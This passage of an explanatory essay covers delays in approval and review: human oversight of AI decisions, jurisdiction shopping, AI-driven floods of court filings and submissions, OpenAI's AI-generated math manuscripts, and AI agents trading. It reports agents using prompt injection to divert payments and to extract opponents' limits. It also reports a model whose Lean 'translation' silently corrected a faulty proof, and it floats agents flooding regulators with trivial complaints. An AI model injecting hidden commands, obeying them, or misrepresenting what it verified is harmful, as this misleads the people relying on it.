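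Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before they start. This would replace the delay in each case with a single delay at the beginning. But the evidence could go out of date whenever the agency changes its AI model.

Defenders of human oversight reply that his evidence mostly comes from badly designed review. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that overseers need the power to change the outcome, enough information about the system and the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Tired or overloaded reviewers may lack self-control, and reviewers whose managers judge them by how many decisions they sign may lack the right intentions.

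The authority to refuse is the easiest of these to write into law, and the AI Act includes it. But it means little if reviewers must defend every refusal and can approve without giving a reason, as with DOGE's tool for deleting regulations. An agency could instead require reviewers to give a short reason for every decision, based on something in the file. That would slow approvals and give courts something to examine, although reviewers may ask AI to write the reasons too.

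Limits on workload matter as much. In the example above, the agency could send the reviewer only the proposed refusals. If the system proposed to refuse 80 of the 400 applications, she would have six minutes for each, and the other 320 people would get their approvals immediately. The agency would miss wrongful approvals, which may be tolerable for a small benefit but not for a license to run a chemical plant.

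Reviewers also need to find out when they were wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people learned to distrust a bad assistant only when they saw the correct answers, but an official who signs a refusal may never hear what happened to the applicant. Agencies could mix files with known errors into the queue, as airport security services do when they show screeners fake images of weapons. This would also measure how many errors reviewers catch, which is the evidence Green asks for.

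Sampling is another way to avoid hurried review. The reviewer could carefully read 48 of the 400 drafts, chosen at random. If the system makes the same mistake in 5% of cases, her sample has a better than 90% chance of including at least one of them. But it would include only two or three of the day's 20 errors on average, so she would correct more cases by skimming all 400 drafts if she caught over 12% of the errors that way. The sample is more useful if careful reading lets her recognize a pattern that she would miss in 72 seconds per draft. She then needs the authority to stop the system and reopen earlier cases. If she can correct only the drafts in her sample, about 18 wrong decisions will still go out every day.

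## Moving to where approval is faster

A law that requires a permit, a hearing or a human reviewer applies only where it is in force, so a company that finds approval too slow in one place can sometimes do the same thing in another. This is called jurisdiction shopping. Regulatory arbitrage is the broader term for exploiting any difference between rules, including differences in how two agencies classify the same machine.

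### When a move pays for itself

A move makes financial sense if:

cost of a month's delay × months saved > cost of moving + value of any market lost

Suppose delay costs a company $2 million a month, approval takes 18 months at home or 6 abroad, and moving costs $15 million. Moving saves 12 months, worth $24 million, so the company comes out $9 million ahead if it keeps all its customers. If moving would lose it business worth more than $9 million, it should stay. These invented variations show other changes that can reverse the answer.

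| Change to the example | Gain from moving, if no market is lost |
|---|---|
| None | $9 million |
| Approval at home takes 13 months | −$1 million |
| AI halves the paperwork, which makes up $2 million of the moving costs | $10 million |
| 20% risk that a court or new government later stops the project, at a cost of $50 million | −$1 million |

The home government can keep the company by cutting its own process to less than 13.5 months, even if approval abroad takes only six. The last row matters a lot because fast approval often depends on a disputed exemption or a new law. The calculation, like the usual measures of waiting time, doesn't account for the neighbors who need some of those months to object.

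### xAI's gas turbines

A local rule allowed xAI to run rented gas turbines at its first Memphis data center for up to 364 days without a permit, according to TechSpot's *EPA shuts down xAI's off-grid turbine loophole at Colossus data center*. The company ran as many as 35 turbines there. It later removed 20 and got permits for the other 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*.

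xAI put the turbines for its second data center, Colossus 2, in Southaven, Mississippi, across the state line and about a mile from the building they power. *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (Rozier, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental agency told xAI it needed no air permit as long as the turbines were "mobile", meaning they sat on trailers, and "temporary", meaning they would run for less than 12 months. xAI began with 18 turbines in August 2025 and had 69 by July 2026. The agency said xAI didn't have to report when it added more.

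Meanwhile, xAI sought a permit for a permanent plant. When the state approved 41 turbines for it, roughly 20 were already running without a permit, according to E&E News' *xAI gets air permit for unauthorized gas turbines*. Supply problems then delayed the permanent turbines, so in July 2026 the agency let 13 of the temporary ones run past the 12-month limit, three of them by up to five months. By then, the exemption had given xAI almost a year of electricity from the site before its permanent plant was ready.

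xAI may have had other reasons to choose Southaven, and crossing the state line didn't take it outside federal law. Each state's air-quality plan must be at least as strict as the federal template, as Earthjustice, an environmental law organization that represents xAI's opponents, points out in a court brief. The company benefited from the way Mississippi officials interpreted an exemption.

EPA's *New Source Performance Standards for Stationary Combustion Turbines*, issued in January 2026, closes the loophole, according to TechSpot, but it also creates a category with lighter requirements for gas turbines that stay in place for up to 24 months. These turbines must meet an emissions limit, but their owners have much less monitoring and reporting to do, partly because ordinary permitting can take longer than the owners need the power. A company can't restart the 24 months by swapping one temporary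 turbine for another. The rule also exempts some portable turbines, but companies can't use that exemption until EPA adopts separate emissions standards for them, according to Trinity Consultants' *EPA Finalizes NSPS KKKKa*.

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI in April 2026. Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case and called the data center "a matter of paramount national security". Judge Debra Brown refused in October because Congress wanted people to be able to sue even when governments decline to enforce the law. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that on October 30 she also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss and held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's plan.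 She had not yet ruled on the NAACP's request for a preliminary injunction, and no court had stopped the turbines in the fifteen months since the first ones arrived.

The plaintiffs estimate that the 27 turbines on the site in April could emit about 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. A court can't later undo people's exposure to that pollution, but federal law allows it to fine the company roughly $120,000 a day for each violation. For a single violation over those 15 months, the maximum would be about $55 million, or less than 0.3% of the $20 billion that xAI has said it will invest in Southaven. A company could treat a fine of that size as a cost of starting early. But a judge who counted each turbine as a separate violation could impose a far larger fine, and an order to switch the turbines off would probably cost the company even more.

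### Data centers outside the Texas pause

A company can also avoid a slow step by changing its project instead of its location. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott told Texas regulators to stop connecting new data centers to the grid until they had audited every project in the queue. The grid operator, ERCOT, postponed its first study under a new approval process, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026). National Law Review's *Texas Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending a Statewide Audit* points out that the pause had no end date and that the state had not published the requirements for passing.

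Jacobs reports in *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* that the order didn't cover data centers that generate all their own power or those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid, such as El Paso. A developer could therefore avoid an open-ended wait by building a private gas plant, if it could get turbines, which also have a long queue.

For projects that still needed environmental permits, this advantage lasted seven weeks. On September 21, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop approving permits for data centers too, which affected projects with gas plants because those plants need air permits. Some construction permits went through anyway. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that after two advocacy groups noticed, the agency suspended those permits, shut down its automated filing system and required paper applications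 so that staff could review them. Officials deliberately returned to a slower manual process because the automated system had let through permits the governor had forbidden.

The agency resumed normal reviews in mid-November, although ERCOT didn't plan to present its full findings until December 10. One of the first permits went to SpaceX, which now owns xAI, for a $24 billion data center, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. By then Abbott had lost his reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium until lawmakers passed stricter rules. Texas had attracted data centers partly by welcoming them, but their rapid growth helped turn voters against them, so a company that moves somewhere for faster approval can't count on approval staying fast.

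### Choosing a zone or a state of incorporation

Próspera, a special economic zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies in regulated industries adopt the rules of one of several dozen approved countries or propose their own. A 2013 Honduran law allowed investors to set up such zones, with their own regulations and courts. The American company Minicircle has used Próspera to offer an experimental gene therapy that the US Food and Drug Administration has not approved. Skipping US drug trials can save years, but it also means going without the evidence they would have produced.

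Honduras repealed the law in 2022, and its Supreme Court declared the zones unconstitutional in 2024. Próspera kept operating, arguing that Honduras had guaranteed its legal status for decades to come. Its developer filed an international arbitration claim for almost $11 billion. Investment treaties can therefore make it expensive for a country to withdraw a faster approval route once companies have used it.

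US companies can change their state of incorporation without moving any offices. This changes the law that governs disputes among shareholders, directors and managers, but not the rules for a factory's emissions or a worker's pay. After a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla in January 2024, shareholders approved reincorporating in Texas that June. A 2025 Texas law lets public companies set a minimum holding of up to 3% of the stock for shareholders who want to sue directors on the company's behalf. Tesla adopted the full 3%, a stake worth tens of billions of dollars. The company thus avoided most of the lawsuits that could have delayed or reversed its decisions, rather than a waiting period.

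Delaware responded to companies leaving by passing a law in 2025 that made it harder to challenge deals with controlling shareholders, and its Supreme Court restored Musk's pay package that December. The new law also affects shareholders of companies that stayed. Lighter rules in one place can therefore weaken safeguards elsewhere when other governments fear losing business to it.

### How AI could make shopping cheaper

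A company comparing jurisdictions has to find each one's rules, estimate how long approval takes, and fill out different forms with similar information. It may also need a local subsidiary with its own registrations and annual reports. AI agents could do much of this work, including translation, and monitor changes in the law. This could matter a lot for an online business, where paperwork may be most of the cost of moving, but it would matter little for a data center, whose main costs are land and equipment.

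Cheaper paperwork could also lead companies to apply in several places at once. Suppose that approval in each place is equally likely to take any time between 6 and 18 months, and that the times are independent. The average wait for the fastest of n applications is:

6 + 12 / (n + 1) months

Suppose a company's application for approval takes 12 months on average, while the fastest of three applications in different places takes an average of 9. If each month of delay costs the company $2 million, filing the two extra applications saves $6 million. That isn't worthwhile if each costs $4 million to prepare, but it is if AI cuts the cost to $1 million each. The company then withdraws the two applications it doesn't need, perhaps after officials have spent months on them. These extra applications would lengthen the wait for other applicants, as speculative requests already do in the queues for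 grid connections.

So far this is a prediction. None of the cases above provides evidence that AI prompted a move or made one cheaper. xAI and Tesla could easily afford lawyers, and officials or legislators had to create the openings the companies used. Better evidence would be more small companies filing in many jurisdictions, with records showing that AI had reduced their cost per filing.

### What keeps companies from leaving

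Many rules depend on where a company sells, even if it is based elsewhere. The GDPR applies to businesses outside the EU that offer goods or services to people there, and the EU's AI Act covers foreign companies that put AI systems on the European market. A company that moves from Paris to Roatán still has to comply if it wants to sell in France. It can avoid such rules only by giving up the market, which for a large company can easily cost more than the delay.

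A large market can also spread its strict rules abroad, because companies want access to it. If making two versions of a product is expensive, a company may follow the stricter standard everywhere. This effect is weaker for software, because a company can switch off a feature in one region and release it elsewhere. Strict European rules, for example, then delay the feature only for Europeans.

Governments can also make moving pointless by enforcing a common minimum standard. The Clean Air Act does this among US states. Between countries, the agreement on a 15% minimum tax for large multinationals lets one government collect the difference when another taxes a company below 15%. But the United States negotiated an exemption from the main rules for companies based there, so such agreements may leave out the countries whose companies matter most.

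Physical ties also limit where people and companies can seek approval. xAI could put its turbines in another state because Memphis is next to the state border, but a homeowner in Barnet gains nothing from quick planning approval in Dubai.

### When the fastest place sets the pace for others

Suppose three countries take 3, 12 and 24 months to approve the same action. If it is a new building, each country gets the building after its own approval process. If it is an online service that any of them can host, people in all three countries may be able to use it after 3 months, unless the slower two can block it. The relevant time is then:

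earliest exposure = shortest approval time among the places from which the action or its effects can reach people

Rules that apply wherever the customer is can still delay products launched from abroad, because a seller usually needs payments, advertising or a local partner, and a government can cut those off. These rules do much less to prevent harms that don't require a customer. Someone who releases a dangerous pathogen or launches a cyberattack from a country with weak oversight doesn't need access to another country's market. The rules work partly for medical treatment. The FDA can keep an unapproved gene therapy off the US market, but it can't stop a patient from getting the therapy in Roatán and flying home.

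Air pollution crosses borders too. According to the NAACP, the Southaven plant threatens the health of families in South Memphis as well as in Mississippi. But people in Memphis don't vote for the Mississippi officials who decided that the turbines needed no permit. Federal law at least gives them a way to sue. When pollution crosses a national border, the people who breathe it may have to wait for their own government to negotiate with the one that allowed it.

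## When AI-written submissions overload reviewers

AI can make applicants wait longer for a decision by making applications easier to write. Each applicant spends less time drafting, but more people apply and the number of reviewers stays the same. A company that files the same application in three places creates a similar problem. It gets an answer sooner, but officials in all three places have to read the application.

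### How cheaper writing lengthens the wait

Suppose an office receives a submissions a week and can review m. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from arrival to completed review, in weeks, is:

average time in the system = 1 / (m − a)

The table applies this to an office that can review 100 submissions a week.

| Arrivals per week | Average time in the system |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 weeks |
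| 90 | 0.1 weeks, or half a working day |
| 99 | 1 week |
| 110 | No stable average, because the backlog grows by 10 a week |

From the second row to the third, arrivals rise by 10% and time in the system rises tenfold. If AI saves each applicant two days of drafting but attracts those extra submissions, the average applicant waits four and a half working days longer and ends up two and a half days worse off. At 110 arrivals, 520 submissions are waiting after a year.

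The model assumes that submissions arrive at random, that review times vary widely around a fixed average, and that one team handles everything in order of arrival. It also assumes that nobody withdraws and that the arrival and review rates stay constant long enough for the average time to settle. The formula is the one used for the carmaker's simulation engineer, with both variabilities set to 1, except that it includes the review as well as the wait. Longer submissions cause delays just as more submissions do. If they cut the team's capacity from 100 to 91 reviews a week, 90 arrivals a week are enough to bring the average time from arrival to completed review to a week.

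Reviewers may also keep up by reading less carefully, in which case the overload leads to worse decisions instead of longer waits.

### Lawsuits by people without lawyers

The best figures come from the US federal courts. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) found that people without a lawyer brought 11.33% of civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. Their average number of cases per quarter rose by 55%, from 4,152 to 6,423, while the number brought by lawyers fell slightly.

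Each case also creates more work. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, counted the motions, responses, orders and other entries in court records during the first 180 days of a case. By the second quarter of 2025, the average case without a lawyer had 23.3 entries, up from 16.9 before AI. Because the number of cases also grew, total entries per court were up 158%. The share of these cases that ended within 180 days hadn't changed, so courts have apparently handled the extra work so far without taking longer.

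The timing of the increase is consistent with AI being a cause, though neither study claims to prove it. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of cases without a lawyer barely changed before ChatGPT and then rose by about three percentage points a year. Shah and Levy found the increase mostly in cases where much of the work is writing a clear account of the facts, such as civil rights complaints, and hardly any in fields such as patents. In their sample of complaints, the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026.

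Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers other explanations for the rise in filings. Filings began to rise in 2021, household debt grew, and in 2025 the federal government cut back the agencies that used to sue on behalf of people who can't afford to. The response also argues that AI detectors are unreliable, especially on legal text, which the benchmark for the detector in question didn't include.

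Cohen-Sasson's figures suggest that AI-written complaints explain only part of the increase in cases. If cases rise by 55%, about 35% of the new total is extra. But in the two categories he examined, his measure detected signs of AI drafting in only 13.9% of the complaints that people wrote without a court form. The gap probably exists both because the measure misses a lot of AI use, including by people who only ask a chatbot for advice, and because something else is also driving people to court.

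Invented citations are easier to trace to AI. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of court decisions about material that AI made up, usually citations to cases that don't exist. It contained about 712 decisions in December 2025, roughly 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to Vaquill (2026), a legal software company. The increase may partly reflect judges looking harder, and the database leaves out inventions that nobody noticed. Lawyers file invented citations too. A clerk may spend much longer searching for a case before concluding that it doesn't exist than the second a chatbot can take to invent it.

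### What the new plaintiffs gain

AI drafting can help the people who file. In Law360's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Zhong, a software engineering manager who is suing with his son, calls AI "a game changer" for people who speak English as a second language and have no legal training. In Cohen-Sasson's data, 79% of the complaints with signs of AI drafting came from people who hadn't appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of the others, so habitual litigants didn't file most of them.

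Drafting help doesn't seem to improve the odds of winning. Complaints with signs of AI had more legal citations, but among cases that had ended, courts dismissed 61% of them and 54% of the others. The difference in win rates was too small to be meaningful. Even so, more people can win if more sue. People without lawyers lost 96% of the time between 1998 and 2017, according to the ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If the new cases are as good as the old ones and 4% still win, the rise in filings would increase the number of winners from about 166 to 257 a quarter, not counting settlements.

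The benefit doesn't go only to the poorest. The share of plaintiffs without lawyers who had their court fees waived fell from 42% to 36%. But many people who can pay a filing fee still can't afford a lawyer. Georgetown Law objects to calling people without lawyers a burden and points out that companies also use AI to file debt-collection cases in bulk.

### Papers, patents and public comments

Elsewhere, the evidence that AI has increased submissions ranges from strong to almost nonexistent. In February 2023, the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received five times its usual number of stories, which its editor blamed on AI, and temporarily closed submissions. arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, said in October 2025 that its computer science section was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, many little more than annotated lists of other papers.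 The section now takes review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has accepted them.

AI conferences are a less clear case. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 papers in 2025, about twice as many as in 2022, but the field was also growing rapidly. Reviewers use AI too, and the detection company Pangram judged 21% of the reviews for the 2026 ICLR conference to be entirely AI-generated. An author may therefore wait months for an expert opinion and receive a review that a chatbot could have written the same day.

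Patent offices and records offices have long queues, but it is unclear how much AI adds to them. More than 800,000 US patent applications were waiting for a first examination in early 2025. That backlog had been building for years, and applicants generally don't have to disclose that they used AI in drafting. US agencies received a record 1.5 million requests for government records in fiscal year 2024, 25% more than the year before, but many were for immigration files that people need for their own cases.

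Public comments are easy to produce in bulk even without AI. In 2017, before ChatGPT, the US telecommunications regulator received about 18 million fake comments on its internet rules. AI makes it easier to vary the wording, so officials can't simply group identical letters. In 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator received more than 20,000 comments against limits on gas heaters, many through an AI-assisted campaign platform. Staff contacted a small sample of the people named on the comments, and some of those who replied said they hadn't written anything. In England, a service called Objector sells AI-assisted objections to planning applications for £45. If many neighbors use it, reading their objections could take up the time that PlanAssist saves, though this effect hasn't been measured so far.

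### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts on 372 groups of related problems, all from an unreleased model. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. If a specialist needed a week to check each manuscript, one person would need almost 14 years to check them all.

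OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts less than a day after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). One contained a sign error, and the other two depended on the same construction. OpenAI also revised 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Correcting one error quickly is little evidence of how many others remain. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some to contain serious errors, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

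Even deciding what to read takes work. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven of interest, only one of which came with a computer-checked proof. Another mathematician was overwhelmed by the list of summaries, which ran to about 40 pages. The writing also varies. One reader called some of the texts AI slop, while another thought the papers he had seen cited other people's work better.

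Mathematicians normally rely on authors to understand their argument, verify it and take responsibility for it, a norm described in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) by AGMAI, an independent advisory group that OpenAI set up. When nobody at a company understands a proof, the first check falls to unpaid readers. OpenAI calls the manuscripts raw research data and has promised to pay for workshops to help mathematicians interpret them. Alex Townsend of Cornell would have preferred OpenAI to publish the computer-checked results first, which would have given reviewers a shorter and more reliable list to start with.

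### What a computer can check in a proof

About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, axioms and results already proved. This check can replace the most laborious part of a referee's work, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the paper's claim. If a file defined "prime" as "odd", Lean would accept a proof that the sum of two primes is always even, which is false for real primes because 2 + 3 = 5.

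A correct Lean proof doesn't show that the written proof it was translated from is correct. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to put into Lean a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model produced a valid Lean proof with the right factors. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might have believed the original argument.

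Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In one place, the paper claims a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean result requires five and is therefore weaker. They don't claim that the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore have good reason to believe the theorem and still need to check the paper before building on its intermediate steps.

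They also have to judge whether a result is new, credits earlier work and deserves attention. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), 32 mathematicians concluded that formal proof should supplement existing practice, and acknowledged that the changes they recommend may temporarily add to the burden on faculty. For OpenAI's next big claim, the bottleneck is five physicists. OpenAI says its model has proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, is mathematically sound. The company is withholding the 1,147-page proof while the physicists decide whether they believe it.

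### Fees, caps and filters

Institutions can reduce the number of submissions or the time each one takes. Every method also risks turning away people with something worth reading.

| Defense | Effect on the queue | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | Fewer submissions | People with valid claims and little money |
| Cap per person | Fewer from heavy users | People who need many attempts |
| Identity check | Fewer fake or anonymous submissions | Outsiders, and people afraid to give their name |
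| Early rejection | Less time per weak submission | People with a good case who present it badly |
| AI triage | Less time spent sorting and checking | People whose submissions the software misreads |

The $405 fee for a federal lawsuit, about twice the typical state fee, didn't prevent the increase in filings. A higher fee might, but it would burden people who earn slightly too much for a waiver. The AI conference IJCAI chose a gentler approach for 2026. It charges $100 per paper but waives the fee if none of the paper's authors has another submission.

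Caps on submissions per person work when a few people submit a lot. Since September 2025, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has accepted at most six applications a year from each lead researcher, after one had submitted more than 40 in a single round. If 970 researchers submit one application each and 30 submit 20 each, a cap of six cuts the total from 1,570 to 1,150. But if AI leads each of the 970 to submit a second application, the total rises to 2,120 despite the cap. Limiting lawsuits per person would probably do little for the federal courts, where so many AI-style complaints come from new plaintiffs. Limiting motions per case might help more.

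Identity checks can catch comments sent in someone else's name, but not a real person who sends ten AI-written letters. arXiv now requires many first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author, where a university email address used to be enough. An endorsement is much harder to get for an independent researcher than for a doctoral student with a well-connected supervisor.

Early rejection has become less reliable because AI makes weak submissions look professional. Reviewers could once treat clumsy writing as a rough and unfair warning sign. US judges can't rely on clumsy writing anyway, because they have to read complaints generously when the people filing them don't have lawyers.

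AI triage is most useful when it checks something specific, such as whether a cited case exists. Charlotin has built a tool that does this. Rejecting text because it looks AI-written is much riskier. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers. Such a filter could exclude Zhong for using the tool that let him take part. Georgetown Law also cites a study in which paraphrasing AI text cut a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%, so people who want to evade the filter often can. Federal judges quoted in Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* favor adapting how courts manage cases over restricting access.

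### Complaints wait in the same queue

The people who review new submissions are often the ones who correct earlier mistakes. A federal judge who reads a doubtful AI-written complaint may also have to decide whether an agency must restore someone's benefits, and only Congress can create more federal judgeships. Referees who check a company's manuscripts have less time to find errors in papers that others already rely on.

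Even a modest delay can use up the correction window. In the earlier example of the company that deleted its customers' records, the regulator had 10 days to spare. If a flood of other complaints keeps the regulator from opening the file for two weeks, the remedy comes four days too late. A company that expects complaints could create this delay on purpose by having agents file thousands of plausible reports about trivial matters.

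An institution can protect urgent cases by taking them first. Suppose the office in the first example receives 110 submissions a week, of which five are requests to stop serious harm, and reviewers drop everything else when one comes in. Under the same assumptions, each urgent request takes about 0.01 weeks on average, or less than half an hour of a 40-hour week, even as the backlog of other submissions grows. This works only while urgent requests remain rare. If an AI system advises every applicant to call their case urgent, reviewers need a quick way to tell which ones are, such as a notice showing when the payments stop.

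## AI agents trading and negotiating with each other

An AI agent can reply to another agent within seconds, whereas a complaint has to wait for a person to read it. Two agents can agree on a price before the people they represent have seen an offer. Programs have traded with each other on financial exchanges for decades, and the exchanges have had to find ways to stop them when something goes wrong.

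### One purchase, step by step

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let copies of Claude buy and sell their belongings for them. The company ran the same market four times in parallel, and the employees later exchanged the goods traded in one of those runs. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes one negotiation over a broken folding bike.

| Step | The bike | Likely time between agents |
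|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Claude interviews each owner for less than ten minutes | Minutes, because a person has to explain what they want |
| Search | The buyer's agent posts that it wants a bike for up to $100 | Seconds |
| Offer | The seller's agent suggests $75 | Seconds |
| Counteroffer | The buyer's agent points out the repairs and offers $55 | Seconds |
| Agreement | They settle on $65 | Seconds, unless an owner has to approve |
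| Payment | Anthropic adjusts the owners' gift cards afterwards | Seconds to authorize, sometimes days to settle |
| Delivery | The owners meet | Hours to weeks |
| Dispute | The buyer would have to complain to a colleague | Days to months |

The agents made deals without asking their owners to approve them, which Anthropic doesn't recommend outside an experiment. If each owner had to approve the price and answered the next morning, a negotiation that took a minute would take a day. But approval might have stopped one agent from mistakenly buying its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

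### How a payment protocol records permission

Online payment systems are designed for a person to click "buy". The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched with Mastercard, PayPal and dozens of other organizations, replaces the click with signed digital records called mandates. A Checkout Mandate covers what an AI agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate covers how it may pay.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* lets a person approve the final purchase if they are present, or approve limits in advance if they aren't, such as a folding bike for at most $70. They do this on a screen run by ordinary software, because the protocol treats the agent as a possible attacker. The agent then finds a bike and signs the specific purchase with its own digital key. The seller and the payment provider check the purchase against the limits, again with ordinary software, and refuse it if the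 bike costs $75. The agent can't present a second permission until it has received a rejection for the first, and the protocol recommends that permissions expire as soon as the task allows.

The seller and payment provider also issue signed receipts. In a dispute, these records can show what the person approved and what each party saw, which should shorten arguments about facts. AP2 doesn't resolve the rest of the dispute, so somebody still has to decide whether the bike matched its description. A valid mandate also doesn't make a purchase sensible, since a second snowboard within the budget would pass every check. Approving limits in advance removes the wait for approval at the time of purchase, but the person can't object to a product they haven't seen.

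### How well agents shop

Microsoft researchers tested agents in a larger, simulated market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, created up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors, with an agent for each. A customer might want a particular dish and live music, and the customer's agent had to ask the restaurants about anything their descriptions left out. The researchers scored each purchase as follows:

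customer's gain = value × fit − price

A purchase counts as worth twice its usual price if it meets every requirement, and nothing otherwise. Someone who requires live music and pays $18 for a meal that normally costs $20 gains $22 if the restaurant meets every requirement, but loses $18 if it has no live music.

When the search returned only the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gains for customers. With an ordinary keyword search, the leading models did worse, but still better than a shopper who picks the cheapest restaurant with the right menu. Raising the number of search results from three to a hundred cut customers' gains by 4% with GPT-4o and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

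The agents also strongly favored the first offer they received, accepting it 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, but for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market it was only 4.5 times, with 60% of purchases going to the first offer and 13.3% to the third. A customer loses nothing by taking the first of several equally good offers, so this result alone doesn't measure how much customers lose. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that it helps explain why more choice lowered the gains, because agents that contacted unsuitable businesses got poor offers early and took them.

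If businesses win by answering first, they have a reason to spend money on speed instead of on better food. A marketplace could remove that advantage by collecting offers for a minute and showing them all at once. The extra minute would hardly matter for a purchase that takes days to deliver.

Some businesses in the simulation also tried to cheat by claiming false awards, inventing health scares about competitors, or hiding commands to an AI system in text that it reads (prompt injection). Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of this. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two smaller open models to send every payment to the cheating business. Companies have since released much better models, but a shopper with a cheap or outdated agent may still meet a seller with a good one.

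### Better instructions or a better model

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent, then had the agents bargain with one another over a used chair, a lease and a job offer. All the agents in the roughly 120,000 negotiations ran on the same model, GPT-4o mini, so the differences between the agents came from their instructions.

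Agents told to be warm reached more agreements, which earned them more points overall when there were several issues to trade off. But when they reached an agreement, they got a smaller share than colder agents did. Dominant agents got a larger share, but the two sides together gained less.

The agent that won the most for itself used prompt injection to make opponents reveal what they were willing to accept, along with a standard bargaining technique. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation. The opposing agents rated it among the worst 4% to deal with. The best agent overall prepared a detailed plan before each negotiation and protected it from opponents. It reached a deal 81% of the time and still won more for itself than about 93% of the other agents.

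In two of its four markets, Anthropic instead varied the model, giving each employee an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, or the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. These differences are large, since half of all items sold for $12 or less. Opus sold the broken bike for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38.

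Telling an agent to bargain hard made no statistically significant difference in Anthropic's markets. This doesn't necessarily contradict Vaccaro and colleagues' findings. Their participants spent days testing detailed strategies, while Anthropic's employees mostly stated a preference in a short interview.

People with the weaker model didn't seem to notice that they were doing worse. They rated the fairness of their deals almost exactly as people with Opus did. Of the 28 employees who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. Anthropic sells both models and has an interest in showing that the better one is worth its price, and its employees aren't typical shoppers. But if the result holds elsewhere, many people won't complain about bad deals because they won't notice them.

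The market that led to real exchanges produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Businesses use automated negotiation too. Since 2022, Walmart has used software from Pactum to renegotiate supplier contracts that its staff would never have had time for. Neither example shows what happens when very large numbers of agents react to one another within seconds, but that has happened in stock markets.

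### The flash crash of May 2010

On May 6, 2010, US share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. An investment firm then used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

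This rule used trading volume as a measure of how many buyers there were. Suppose traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, so the program sells 900. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, then pass contracts back and forth until volume reaches 50,000. The program sells 4,500 in the next minute, although nobody new wants to own them. Something similar happened that afternoon. The times below come mainly from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), the report by the US futures and securities regulators (the CFTC and SEC), as quoted by Mother Jones (2010) and summarized in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

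| Time | Event |
|---|---|
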